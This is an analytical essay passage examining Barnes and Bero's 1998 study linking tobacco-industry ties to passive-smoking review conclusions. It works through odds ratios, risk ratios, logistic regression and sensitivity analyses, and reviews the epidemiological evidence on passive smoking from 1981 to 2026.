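*Checklists for review articles* observes that the published lists all deal with the same sources of bias, from how the reviewer framed the question to how the reviewer interpreted the results. These lists assess how a review was done, and a careful reviewer can still reach a wrong conclusion. Someone who searched thoroughly in 1982 would have found only a few studies, and could have earned a high score for a review concluding that it was still unclear whether passive smoking causes lung cancer. Someone who cited three favourite papers and claimed that it does would have scored badly, even though the claim was correct.

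There is also no outside standard for checking the score. AHRQ describes a study by Juni and colleagues, who applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials of a treatment to prevent blood clots. Trials that rated well on one scale rated poorly on another, and the estimated benefit of the treatment depended on which scale was used to identify the "good" trials. One feature, whether the people assessing the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received, was more informative than the total scores. This is a reason to publish separate marks for search, selection and appraisal when scoring passive-smoking reviews, since a single total can hide very poor selection in a well-presented review.

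Assessors also see only what the author wrote down. Shea (2017), introducing a later instrument called AMSTAR 2, warns that the quality of reporting may reflect how clearly authors write more than how they did the work. A careful scientist who left out a paragraph on methods could therefore score lower than a consultant with professional editors.

The score also does little to catch a slanted question. A reviewer might ask only whether any single study has proved that smoke at work causes lung cancer. That question is clear and focused, but it almost guarantees the answer no. Bero reports that research has found no consistent link between industry sponsorship and methodological quality, and lists the framing of the question as one of the other ways a sponsor can affect the outcome.

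### Quality and conclusions in two other studies

Barnes and Bero had already used blinded scoring in their 1997 study of original research on passive smoking. They compared the 68 symposium articles that met their criteria with a random sample of 68 articles from peer-reviewed journals. Two assessors who did not know the hypotheses or the articles' origins scored each article's quality from 0 to 1. The symposium articles scored lower, even after Barnes and Bero allowed for study design, topic, conclusion and acknowledged funding. The P value was 0.027, which does not measure the size of the gap but means that, if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than 3 of 100 such comparisons.

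Quality had no association with the articles' conclusions in that study. This suggests that the assessors did not mark articles down for doubting that passive smoking was harmful, since those articles should otherwise have scored lower. This evidence applies only partly to the 1998 study, because a report of original research usually has a methods section that an assessor can check, while a narrative review may contain little besides its argument.

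A study of back-pain treatment found a different pattern. In an early conference paper, *Manipulating the evidence?*, Assendelft, Koes and Bouter counted more than 50 reviews of spinal manipulation but only about 30 randomised trials, and noted that the reviewers' conclusions varied substantially. For the full study, *The relationship between methodological quality and conclusions in reviews of spinal manipulation* (1995), Assendelft, Koes and colleagues collected English and Dutch reviews that covered at least two trials. Two assessors independently scored each review from 0 to 100%.

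Assendelft and colleagues classified 34 of the 51 reviews as positive about spinal manipulation and 17 as neutral. The median quality score was only 23%, but nine of the ten best reviews were positive. Reviews were also more likely to be positive if the team included a practitioner of manipulation, a professional interest that a search for company funding would have missed.

Better reviews of spinal manipulation for back pain tended to favour it, while reviews on the two sides of the passive-smoking question did not differ in quality. The back-pain pattern does not show that manipulation works, because people who believed in it may have put more effort into their reviews, and careful reviewing cannot repair weak trials. *Efficacy of Spinal Manipulation and Mobilization*, a later article, adds that when researchers re-examined some individual trials, the data supported conclusions that conflicted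 with the published ones. An investigator therefore has to classify what an author concluded and judge separately whether the evidence supports it.

### How far blinding can work

Removing names, affiliations and journal titles stops an assessor from rewarding a famous epidemiologist or penalising a known tobacco consultant, but the assessor still sees the argument. That is enough to recognise a review that discusses the flaws in studies of smokers' spouses at length and then recommends better ventilation, or one that ends by calling for smoke-free workplaces. A reference list full of one person's papers may also reveal the author.

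Investigators can hide their hypothesis from assessors more reliably than they can hide which side an article takes, but someone who classifies a hundred reviews as "harmful" or "not harmful" may well guess the hypothesis. By the mid-1990s, an assessor trained in health research would also probably have believed that passive smoking was harmful. They could in good faith find the sceptical reviews less convincing and give them lower marks for appraisal and discussion, where the instrument leaves the most room for judgement.

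Investigators can test the blinding by asking assessors, after scoring, to guess whether each author had industry ties. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the investigators can check whether reviews by suspected industry authors scored lower than their search and selection of studies would justify.

Different assessors could also judge quality and conclusions. In 1998 the same two people judged both, so an impression formed in one task could have affected the other. One group could score quality from copies without the abstract and closing section, while another classifies the conclusions from those passages alone. Language models could divide the coding in the same way. This works best for systematic reviews, which have a separate methods section. Narrative reviews argue their case throughout, so removing everything that reveals the author's position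 might leave very little to score.

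## Calculating how strongly ties predicted conclusions

Once an investigator has recorded each review's conclusion and its authors' ties, the basic comparison needs only four numbers. In this table of Barnes and Bero's results, "harmful" covers every review they did not class as "not harmful".

| | "Not harmful" | "Harmful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-affiliated | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Unaffiliated | 10 | 65 | 75 |
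| Total | 39 | 67 | 106 |

Drawing up the table also helps catch mistakes. The BMJ reported that industry-affiliated authors wrote 31 of the 39 "not harmful" reviews, but its next sentence gave the number as 29. The correct number is 29, because unaffiliated authors wrote the other ten. The reporter probably used the row total instead of the first cell.

If ties had nothing to do with conclusions, about 37% of the reviews in each group would have concluded "not harmful". That would be 11 or 12 of the 31 industry-affiliated reviews, but the actual number was 29. If every review was an independent judgement, the probability of at least 29 by chance is less than one in a trillion.

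### Odds and the odds ratio

Statisticians distinguish between "odds" and "probability", though people often use the words interchangeably. The probability of an outcome is the number of times it happened divided by the total number of cases. The odds are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not.

For industry-affiliated reviews, the probability of a "not harmful" conclusion was 29/31, or 94%, and the odds were 29/2, or 14.5. For unaffiliated reviews, the probability was 10/75, or 13%, and the odds were 10/65, or about 0.154. Dividing the first group's odds by the second's gives the odds ratio:

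(29/2) ÷ (10/65) = (29 × 65) / (2 × 10) = 94.25

Statisticians call this a crude odds ratio because it doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups. Bland and Altman (2000) write in *The odds ratio* that medical researchers use the measure widely partly because it estimates the relationship between two yes-or-no variables and comes with a confidence interval. Here the two variables are whether a review had an industry-affiliated author and whether it concluded "not harmful".

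The usual way to get the interval is to work with logarithms. The natural logarithm of 94.25 is 4.546. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is the square root of the sum of one over each cell:

√(1/29 + 1/2 + 1/10 + 1/65) = 0.806

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.58, on either side of 4.546. Converting its ends back from logarithms gives about 19 and 458. The interval is wide mainly because only two industry-affiliated reviews concluded "harmful". Those two contribute 0.5 of the 0.65 total under the square root.

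The interval shows the uncertainty about how strongly ties and conclusions went together in whatever process produced the reviews. Barnes and Bero tried to collect every review, and if they succeeded, 94% and 13% are the right figures for the English-language reviews of those years. But the same scientists and companies could easily have produced a slightly different set of 106, with one or four exceptions in the industry-affiliated group.

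### Why "88 times more likely" is wrong

Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio of 88.4 after adjusting for other factors. The BMJ wrote that a review by industry-affiliated authors was "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. That is impossible because 13% of the unaffiliated reviews reached that conclusion, and 88 times 13% is more than 1,100%.

The phrase "times as likely" refers to a different measure, the risk ratio, which is one probability divided by another. Here the risk ratio is 94% divided by 13%, or about 7, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 13. Even if all 31 industry-affiliated reviews had concluded "not harmful", the ratio would have been only 7.5.

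Bero makes a similar mistake in the later chapter for the European Environment Agency, and also reverses the comparison. According to the chapter, reviews concluding "not harmful" were about 90 times more likely to be industry-funded than reviews concluding "harmful". The correct calculation uses the table's columns and compares industry ties rather than funding. Industry-affiliated authors wrote 29 of the 39 "not harmful" reviews (74%) and 2 of the 67 "harmful" ones (3%), so the first share is about 25 times the second.

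The same table gives risk ratios of 7 and 25, and both are correct. The 7 applies when predicting a review's conclusion from whether its author has a tie, and the 25 applies when using the conclusion to predict whether the author has a tie.

The mistake is common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a guide for global health researchers, gives the example of a subsidy for malaria tests. People who received the subsidy were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, but the odds ratio was 2.7. The guide warns that journalists and other readers tend to take the figure as a ratio of probabilities, even when researchers carefully write "2.7 times the odds".

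This matters more when the outcome is common. If something happens to 1 person in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999 and the two measures are nearly equal. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, warn that an odds ratio can greatly overstate the risk ratio when the outcome occurs in more than 10% of cases. They examined 288 clinical trials from five leading medical journals and found 24 that gave an odds ratio for a yes-or-no main outcome. In five of those, the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%. Of the passive-smoking reviews, 37% had the outcome, and the crude odds ratio is more than 13 times the risk ratio.

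Statisticians were arguing about this in 1998. Five months after the news report, Deeks wrote in *When can odds ratios mislead?* (1998) that researchers should use odds ratios only in logistic regression and in case-control studies, which select people by whether they have a disease. A reader replying on the BMJ website to another letter, by Altman, Deeks and Sackett, defended the odds ratio. The reader called it "philosophically unsound" to rely on relative risk, another name for the risk ratio, because that measure takes account of events but not non-events.

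In the passive-smoking table, the risk ratio depends on which conclusion is counted. Industry-affiliated reviews were 7.0 times as likely as unaffiliated reviews to conclude "not harmful", while unaffiliated reviews were 13.4 times as likely to conclude "harmful" (87% against 6%). The odds ratio is 94.25 either way, because it is the product of the two risk ratios. That consistency is useful for calculation, but multiplying the ratios also makes the number large and hard for most readers to interpret.

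It is better to report the two percentages first. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial, advises readers to be wary of studies that publish only relative measures, since these can make a small absolute difference look important. Here the absolute difference is 80 percentage points, so the percentages are striking on their own.

### What logistic regression does

The crude comparison can't rule out that something else about the industry-affiliated reviews explains their conclusions. For example, they might have been older and written when there was less evidence of harm. There are too few reviews to check this by comparing only closely matched ones, such as peer-reviewed reviews of lung cancer from 1988 with and without industry ties. Two kinds of peer-review status, three groups of topics and 16 years of publication make 96 combinations, and with 106 reviews,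 most combinations would contain one review or none.

Logistic regression gets around this by assuming that each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other factors are. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

log odds of "not harmful" = a + b₁(tie) + b₂(quality) + b₃(no peer review) + b₄(lung cancer) + b₅(heart disease) + b₆(year)

"Tie" is 1 for an industry-affiliated review and 0 for any other, and the peer-review and topic terms work the same way. A computer finds the values of a and the six b's that make the 106 actual conclusions most probable. Converting each b back from a logarithm gives the odds ratio for that factor with the other five held constant. For industry ties, b₁ is about 4.48, which gives an odds ratio of 88.4.

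Bero reprints the whole model:

| Factor | Odds ratio for "not harmful" | 95% interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry tie | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 | below 0.001 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | below 0.1 to 67.5 | 0.83 |
| Not peer reviewed | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 | 0.70 |
| Lung cancer, compared with other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 | 0.63 |
| Heart disease, compared with other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 | 0.67 |
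| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.45 |

Adjusting for the other five factors lowered the odds ratio for industry ties only from 94.25 to 88.4. Differences in date, topic, peer review and measured quality therefore explain almost none of the gap between the two groups. The gap could still be due to something Barnes and Bero did not measure, such as what the authors believed before they had any contact with the industry.

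Before the analysis, Barnes and Bero had also predicted that "not harmful" reviews would be poorer in quality, appear in symposium proceedings without peer review and have industry-affiliated authors. They included topic and year only because either might distort the comparison. Because they had predicted the result for ties, it is more convincing than if they had tried six factors and reported whichever one stood out. The data did not support the other two predictions.

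### What the model cannot show about quality

Bero writes that ties appear to influence conclusions "independent of methodological quality". The model supports this if it means that ties were still associated with conclusions after adjusting for quality scores. The phrase could also mean that quality made no difference to conclusions, which the model cannot show.

The interval for quality runs from below 0.1 to 67.5, so a better score might have cut the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion by more than 90% or raised them 67-fold. In a study this imprecise, random variation could easily hide a large effect. The P value of 0.83 does not mean there is an 83% probability that quality was irrelevant.

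Part of that width may come from the units. If Barnes and Bero entered the scores on the 0-to-1 scale of their 1997 study, the odds ratio of 1.5 compares a review that scored zero with a perfect one, and few pairs of reviews would differ that much. For two reviews a fifth of the scale apart, the same result gives an odds ratio of about 1.1, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.3. That upper limit is far below 67.5, but a modest difference in quality could still halve or double the odds.

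The interval for year of publication, by contrast, looks narrow, but the odds ratio is probably for a single year. If so, it compounds, and over ten years the upper limit of 1.3 becomes nearly 14 and the lower limit of 0.9 becomes about 0.35. The model therefore neither confirms nor excludes a substantial fall in "not harmful" conclusions, which one would expect as evidence of harm accumulated.

The results for topic are just as imprecise. Reviews of lung cancer could have had anywhere from a fifth to ten times the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion compared with reviews of other outcomes. Barnes and Bero wrote, in a passage the BMJ quoted, that ties were the only factor associated with "not harmful" conclusions "no matter how we analysed the data". This is accurate if "associated" means statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that they tested the other factors thoroughly and found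 them unimportant.

### Six estimates from 39 reviews

The number of cases with the rarer outcome usually limits how many odds ratios a logistic regression can estimate reliably. Only 39 reviews concluded "not harmful", and the model estimates six odds ratios, so there are 6.5 of these reviews per estimate. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten. Statisticians disagree about how strictly to apply that rule, but with too few cases, logistic regression tends to give odds ratios that are too far from 1 and confidence intervals that are not quite reliable.

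The main estimate is especially fragile because only two industry-affiliated reviews concluded "harmful". If there had been none, the crude odds ratio would have been infinite because its denominator would have been zero. One standard remedy for very small counts is to add half a review to each of the table's four cells. This lowers the crude odds ratio from 94.25 to 73.6 without changing how any review was classified.

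Small changes in classification move it further. Each row below changes the published counts in one way, assuming one review per author.

| Change to the data | Industry-affiliated "not harmful" | Unaffiliated "not harmful" | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 31 (94%) | 10 of 75 (13%) | 94.3 | 7.0 |
| One industry-affiliated review moves to "harmful" | 28 of 31 (90%) | 10 of 75 (13%) | 60.7 | 6.8 |
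| One of the two exceptions moves to "not harmful" | 30 of 31 (97%) | 10 of 75 (13%) | 195.0 | 7.3 |
| Three unaffiliated authors of "not harmful" reviews were hidden consultants | 32 of 34 (94%) | 7 of 72 (10%) | 148.6 | 9.7 |
| Three unaffiliated authors of "harmful" reviews were hidden consultants | 29 of 34 (85%) | 10 of 72 (14%) | 36.0 | 6.1 |

A single disputed review can thus change the odds ratio from 94 to either 61 or 195. The last two rows show how much an uneven search for ties could distort the result. Three hidden consultants would raise the odds ratio to about 149 or lower it to 36, depending on whose records the investigator searched more thoroughly.

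The model assumes that an industry tie multiplies the odds by the same amount in a peer-reviewed journal as in a symposium volume. Peer reviewers might have restrained industry-affiliated authors, which would make the effect smaller in journals. Testing this would require comparing how often industry-affiliated authors concluded "harmful" in each place, but only two of their reviews reached that conclusion, which is too few for the comparison.

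### What remains certain

In every row of the table above, at least 85% of the industry-affiliated reviews concluded "not harmful", compared with at most 14% of the others. The odds ratio varies so much between rows because the industry-affiliated percentage is close to 100, where a change of three percentage points can double the odds.

Converting odds ratios into probabilities makes the uncertainty easier to judge. The conversion requires the rate of "not harmful" conclusions among unaffiliated reviews. *Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks* shows why, since one odds ratio can imply many different risk ratios. If 1% of unaffiliated reviews had concluded "not harmful", an odds ratio of 88.4 would imply that 47% of industry-affiliated reviews did, a risk ratio of 47. If 50% of unaffiliated reviews had, the same odds ratio would imply 99%, a risk ratio of 2.

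Applied to the actual baseline of 13%, the adjusted odds ratio of 88.4 implies that 93% of comparable industry-affiliated reviews would conclude "not harmful". The bottom of the interval, 16.4, implies 72%, and the top, 476.5, implies 99%, so a 29-fold range in the odds ratio corresponds to a difference of 27 percentage points.

The starting point of 13% is uncertain too, because it comes from 75 reviews. The 95% interval is about 79% to 98% for the industry-affiliated group and 7% to 23% for the unaffiliated group. The low end of the affiliated group's interval is more than three times the high end of the unaffiliated group's.

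These intervals are valid only if each review is a separate judgement, and some authors probably wrote several. If every author had written three reviews and reached the same conclusion each time, the 106 reviews would contain only about 35 separate judgements. The crude odds ratio would still be 94, but its standard error would grow by the square root of three, and the interval would widen from 19–458 to about 6–1,450. That interval would still exclude 1, the value for no association, but its lower end would be much closer to it.

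Repeat authorship could matter more than the average suggests, because if one person wrote both of the industry-affiliated reviews that concluded "harmful", the size of the odds ratio would depend largely on that person. Statistical software can widen the confidence intervals to allow for several reviews by the same author, but the usual corrections work poorly when a group contains only a handful of authors. With so few, listing them and showing what each concluded is more informative.

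### What a reader who counted reviews would have seen

A legislator or reporter who simply counted all 106 reviews would have found that 37% judged passive smoking not harmful. Among the unaffiliated reviews, the figure was 13%. Industry-affiliated authors wrote 29% of the reviews but 74% of the "not harmful" ones, nearly tripling the apparent share of dissent.

Most people would have read only a few of the 106 reviews. An official who picked three at random had a 75% chance of getting at least one that judged passive smoking not harmful, and would probably have concluded that experts disagreed. Picking three from the unaffiliated reviews would have reduced that chance to 35%.

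Knowing about ties would have helped such a reader a good deal. In this collection, the odds were nearly three to one that a "not harmful" review had an industry-affiliated author, and more than 30 to one that a "harmful" review did not. But most reviews had no funding statement, so few readers could have known which to set aside.

The count was also easy to change. Another 32 industry-affiliated reviews, 30 of them concluding "not harmful", would have brought the "not harmful" share of the literature to exactly half, even with no new studies of passive smoking and no unaffiliated author changing their mind.

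## Establishing which conclusion was correct

Barnes and Bero would have calculated the same odds ratio if passive smoking were harmless. In that case, the 29 industry-affiliated reviews that judged it not harmful would have been right, and most of the unaffiliated reviews would have been wrong. Finding out which group was mistaken takes evidence about passive smoking itself.

The original studies are a better standard for judging the reviews than the official reports, which are not quite enough on their own. None of the scientists who wrote the American reports of 1986 had industry ties, so treating their conclusions as correct comes close to letting reviewers without ties judge those with them. The official reports are still useful as a record of what well-informed people thought the studies showed at the time.

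### How the evidence accumulated

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study that followed 91,540 non-smoking wives for 14 years. Those whose husbands smoked died of lung cancer more often than those whose husbands did not. Researchers in Greece and the United States published similar comparisons the same year. According to *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, both estimated a higher risk, but the American result was not statistically significant.

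The US Surgeon General reviewed these three studies in 1982 and judged them "not sufficient to conclude that passive or involuntary smoking causes lung cancer", but warned that passive smoking might be a serious public health problem. *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke*, the Surgeon General's 2006 report, describes how that position changed. By 1986 the Surgeon General, the National Research Council and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had all concluded that passive smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. The council put the increase at 25% for non-smokers married to smokers. The Surgeon General also relied on existing evidence about active smoking, since non-smokers absorb components of the same smoke.

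For its 1992 assessment, the Environmental Protection Agency pooled 31 studies and attributed about 3,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to passive smoking. A court ruled against the assessment on procedural grounds in 1998, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2002 because the assessment was only advisory and the courts had no power to review it. The lawsuit therefore provides little evidence about whether the agency was right.

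In 1997 Hackshaw, Law and Wald published *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke*, which pooled 37 studies containing 4,626 cases of lung cancer and found a 24% higher risk in non-smokers who lived with a smoker. A large European study that IARC had started ten years earlier followed in 1998. Bero reports that it found a 16% higher risk for spouses of smokers and a 17% higher risk for people exposed at work. For exposure in either place, the confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 1.47, so the study taken alone was compatible with no effect. Its estimate was also close to the one Hackshaw and colleagues had obtained from other studies.

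IARC classed passive smoking as a cause of cancer in humans in 2004, and the Surgeon General's 2006 report extended the official American conclusions to heart disease. Two large syntheses appeared in 2024, one by Possenti, Romelli and colleagues, in *Association between second-hand smoke exposure and lung cancer risk in never-smokers*, and one by Flor, Anderson and colleagues, in *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*. The pooled estimates for lung cancer have moved little since 1997:

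| Source | Studies | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackshaw and colleagues, 1997 | 37 | 1.24 | 1.13–1.36 |
| U.S. Surgeon General, 2006 (spouses) | 52 | 1.21 | 1.13–1.30 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2015, citing a 2007 analysis | 55 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Possenti and colleagues, 2024 | 82 | 1.24 | 1.16–1.32 |
| Flor and colleagues, 2024 | 104 | 1.37 | 0.94–1.99 |

These are not five independent confirmations, because each analysis reuses many of the same studies.

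The last interval is much wider because Flor and colleagues allowed for unexplained disagreement between studies. Without that allowance it would be 1.30 to 1.45. They rated the lung cancer evidence as weak, two stars out of five, but still called passive smoking "irrefutably harmful". Both can be true because the stars combine the size of an association with how consistently researchers find it, so a small effect measured in many different ways gets few stars. For heart disease they estimated 1.26, and the interval stayed above 1 even with the allowance (1.05 to 1.52).

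Official bodies still conclude that passive smoking is harmful. In a factsheet for the European Union, IARC (2026) states that it can cause heart disease and stroke in people who have never smoked. According to the *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* (2026), passive smoking accounts for 16% to 24% of lung cancers among the EU's never-smokers and long-term former smokers.

### Why a relative risk near 1.2 left room for argument

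Lung cancer is rare in people who have never smoked, so reliably detecting a relative risk of 1.2 requires a very large study. A study comparing patients with an equal number of healthy people, half of whom live with smokers, would need about 1,900 patients to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The 37 studies that Hackshaw and colleagues pooled averaged 125 patients, and a study of that size would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of one. Most sound studies of a real effect would therefore have come out "not significant", which supports Wald and Cuckle's warning against treating such results as evidence of no risk.

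Pooling studies reduces random error but doesn't correct errors that push every study in the same direction. Active smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten or more, and no plausible questionnaire error could produce an increase that large. But an error affecting 2% or 3% of participants might produce a relative risk of 1.2. The U.S. Surgeon General conceded in 2006 that researchers cannot easily rule out other explanations for an increase this small.

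A small relative risk can still matter a great deal. Peto and Doll calculated in 1986 that a relative risk of 1.2 would add about 1 in 1,000 to a person's lifetime risk of lung cancer, more than 100 times the risk from 20 years in a typical building containing asbestos. Heart disease is so common that a similar relative increase causes far more deaths. In 2005 California's environmental agency estimated that passive smoking caused about 3,400 lung cancer deaths and about 46,000 deaths from heart conditions a year in the United States.

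### Smokers who say they have never smoked

The industry side's best objection was that some people who tell researchers they have never smoked actually have. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so these people are more common among the "non-smokers" with smoking spouses, and their own smoking raises that group's cancer rate.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose passive smoking does nothing, and active smokers have ten times a non-smoker's risk. Suppose also that, among people classed as non-smokers, 3% of those with smoking husbands actually smoke, compared with 1% of those with non-smoking husbands. The first group's average risk is 0.97 + (0.03 × 10), or 1.27 times that of a true non-smoker, and the second group's is 0.99 + (0.01 × 10), or 1.09 times. The relative risk is then 1.27 / 1.09, or 1.17, which is about what the European study reported, even though passive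 smoking has no effect in this example.

But if the people who deny having smoked are mostly light or former smokers with three times the normal risk, the same calculation gives only 1.04. The objection therefore holds only if they are fairly heavy smokers, or if there are a lot of lighter ones.

Another error works in the opposite direction. A woman with a non-smoking husband counts as unexposed even if she spends all day in a smoky office. If smoke from elsewhere raises her risk by 8%, and the true increase for smokers' wives is 30%, a study would find an increase of only about 20% (1.30 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.20). Peto and Doll had pointed out both errors in 1986. Hackshaw and colleagues adjusted for errors in both directions and for diet, which raised their estimate from 24% to 26%. The adjustments also made it less certain, widening the confidence interval to 7–47%.

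Comparing regions also tests the objection, without guessing how many people lie. Where few women smoke, few smokers can pass as non-smokers, so the false association should be smaller. Far fewer women smoked in much of Asia than in North America, yet the U.S. Surgeon General found a relative risk of 1.43 in Asian studies and 1.15 in those from the United States and Canada. Possenti and colleagues found the same pattern, with 1.33 for Asia and 1.12 for North and Central America. Other things differ between the continents, including air pollution and how much smoke people breathe at home, but it's hard to see how misreporting alone would produce the larger figure where fewer women smoke.

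Possenti and colleagues estimated a relative risk of 1.10 for exposure to 10 cigarettes a day and 1.21 for 20. This rise is weaker evidence of harm from passive smoking than it looks, because wives of heavy smokers may be more likely to smoke secretly, which would produce a similar slope.

Estimates from body chemistry avoid the problem because they don't use the spouse studies. Researchers measure how much smoke non-smokers take in, using cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, and scale down the known risk of active smoking to match. Peto and Doll got an increase in risk of about 10% this way, and Hackshaw and colleagues got 19%. Both calculations assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, which Peto and Doll considered so doubtful that they preferred direct observation. Still, the true increase could be zero only if there were a dose below which tobacco smoke causes no cancer,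 and scientists generally thought that unlikely for most carcinogens.

### Diet and Lee's corrections

Households with a smoker differ from other households in ways besides smoke exposure. They may eat fewer vegetables or have less education, for example, and either could be associated with a higher risk of lung cancer. This is confounding, in which a third factor creates or exaggerates an association between two others.

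P. N. Lee, the tobacco-industry consultant, pressed this objection for decades alongside the one about misreported smoking. In his 1998 letter he suggested that one might even argue that Hackshaw and colleagues had not conclusively shown any effect on lung cancer. *Environmental tobacco smoke exposure and lung cancer* (Lee, Fry and colleagues, 2016) gives his later calculations, which cover 93 studies and start from a relative risk of 1.10. Adjusting for confounding reduced the risk to 1.06, and correcting for misreported smoking reduced it further to 1.03 (interval 0.99 to 1.07). The starting figure is probably lower than the usual 1.2 because it measures the effect of a fixed amount of smoking by the husband. The proportional reduction is therefore more informative than the risks themselves, and on Lee's assumptions it is about two thirds of the excess risk.

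The analysis is serious and transparent, but it does not show that passive smoking is "not harmful". An interval from 0.99 to 1.07 is consistent with no effect, but also with an increase in risk that would matter across a population. After both corrections, the Asian studies still gave an estimate of 1.09, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.15. The North American studies gave 0.96, with an interval that also included 1.

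Lee and Hackshaw disagree mainly about which corrections to make. Lee made two, and both lower the estimate. Hackshaw and colleagues also corrected for smoke breathed by the comparison group, which raises the estimate. Omitting that correction is hard to justify for the 1960s and 1970s, when almost everyone breathed some tobacco smoke.

Researchers have recently tried to avoid confounding by using genetics. In an abstract covered by ReachMD's *Mendelian Randomization Meta-Analysis Links Predicted ETS Exposure to Lung Cancer and COPD* (2026), Woolf and colleagues used inherited differences as a stand-in for exposure and linked passive smoking to lung cancer. This adds only a little to the evidence, since genes that predict living among smokers may also predict smoking.

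### Studies that nobody published

If researchers publish positive results and leave the rest unpublished, a pooled estimate will be too high. Misakian and Bero looked for this bias in *Publication Bias and Research on Passive Smoking* (1998) by tracing both published and unpublished work. They found that studies without significant results were published, but about two years later than the others.

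A delay like that would mislead early reviewers more than later ones. The Surgeon General's figures fit this, with a pooled relative risk of 1.30 for studies published from 1981 to 1986 and 1.20 for each of the two later periods. The relative risk was also higher in studies with 55 or fewer cases (1.44) than in those with at least 100 (1.18), as one would expect if small studies with unremarkable results tended to go unpublished. But the confidence interval for the large studies, 1.08 to 1.29, still excluded 1.

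Unpublished studies whose results averaged no effect would also need to contain more than four times as much statistical information as the 37 published studies to make Hackshaw's result statistically insignificant. Possenti and colleagues and Flor and colleagues tested for missing studies of lung cancer and found no sign of them, except in Possenti's analysis of childhood exposure, though such tests can fail to detect missing studies. Publication bias probably inflated the early estimates somewhat, but it is a poor explanation for all of them.

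### Enstrom and Kabat's null result

In 2003 the BMJ published a study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat that seemed to support the industry's position. They had taken the Californian participants in a large American Cancer Society study begun in 1959 and followed them for several more decades. The industry's Center for Indoor Air Research paid for part of the work. They found that non-smokers married to smokers did not die of lung cancer or heart disease noticeably more often than other non-smokers. Possenti and colleagues later included the results in their analysis, listing the relative risk of lung cancer as 0.94 for women (0.66 to 1.33) and 0.63 for men (0.33 to 1.22).

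Both intervals include 1.2, so the study was compatible with the disputed risk. In an editorial in the same issue, *Effect of passive smoking on health*, Davey Smith (2003) accepted that the results belonged in future meta-analyses but thought Enstrom and Kabat might have overemphasised the negative side of the results. He also noted that researchers doing meta-analyses had usually left out an earlier, industry-funded analysis of the Cancer Society's data, although it would have contributed more events than any other study. The usual reason was that its results were not in a form that others could combine.

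The American Cancer Society was among the critics of Enstrom's study. The study ran so long that a husband who smoked in 1959 might have quit, died or divorced long before his wife fell ill. Non-smokers' wives would also have breathed plenty of smoke elsewhere in those years. Both problems would push the relative risk towards 1. Enstrom replied in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* (2007) that the results did not differ materially from those of other American studies, particularly for women. On heart disease, he cited a meta-analysis that he and Kabat had published in 2006. If he is right, the study mostly agrees with the rest of the literature and is therefore poor evidence against it.

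Enstrom and Kabat's result looks less odd now than it did in 2003. In the Surgeon General's 2006 analysis, studies that followed people over time (cohort studies) gave a relative risk of 1.29. Possenti and colleagues, whose analysis included Enstrom and Kabat's study, found a relative risk of 1.07 (interval 0.99 to 1.16) in cohort studies and 1.30 in case-control studies, in which researchers ask patients and healthy people about past exposure. Ni, Xu and Wang (2018), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review in Environmental Tobacco Smoke Risk*, found a similar gap among women, with 1.17 in cohort studies and 1.35 in case-control studies. Patients looking for a cause may remember more smoke than healthy people do, which would make the case-control figure too high. Cohort researchers often ask about exposure only once, which would make the cohort figure too low.

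One American cohort of 76,304 women suggests that the single question matters. *Lung cancer in never-smoking females* (2026) found no significant increase in their risk from passive smoking overall, but women with at least 30 years of exposure at home had 1.61 times the risk (interval 1.00 to 2.58). In *Indoor Air Pollution and Lung Cancer Risk* (2026), the combined figure for four cohorts was 1.44, though these are only four of the 25 that Possenti and colleagues pooled. The true relative risk for lung cancer could well be 1.1 rather than 1.25. Passive smoking would still be harmful, because it would still raise the risk of cancer and it also causes heart disease and illness in children.

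### What a reviewer could defend in 1982, 1990 and 1995

The 106 reviews predate the later studies, so the fair way to judge each one is by the evidence available when it was written. Whether its conclusion was correct also depends on whether the reviewer wrote "not proven" or "not harmful".

In 1982, "not proven" was a sound conclusion about whether passive smoking caused lung cancer. The Surgeon General said much the same about the same three studies. "Not harmful" was already too strong, because all three studies pointed towards harm and none was large enough to rule it out.

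By 1990 the situation had changed. The studies published up to 1986 give a pooled relative risk of 1.30 (interval 1.13 to 1.50), though few reviewers at the time would have done that calculation. Even after Lee's corrections, the studies of the 1980s gave a relative risk of 1.08, and the interval excluded 1. A careful reviewer could still have doubted that the association was causal. Peto and Doll, who had no sympathy for the industry, had called the evidence "equivocal" in 1986, though they thought it reasonable to count a possible cancer hazard in favour of restricting smoking. But a reviewer who wrote "not harmful" in 1990 had to explain away three official reports and the growing evidence on children's breathing.

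By 1995 a general conclusion that passive smoking was "not harmful" was not defensible. The Environmental Protection Agency had pooled its 31 studies, and Law wrote in 1993 that experts considered the evidence conclusive for lung cancer in adults and respiratory disease in children. A determined sceptic could still argue that bias explained the lung cancer results, but that argument did not address the evidence on children, which Lee's 1992 book did not examine.

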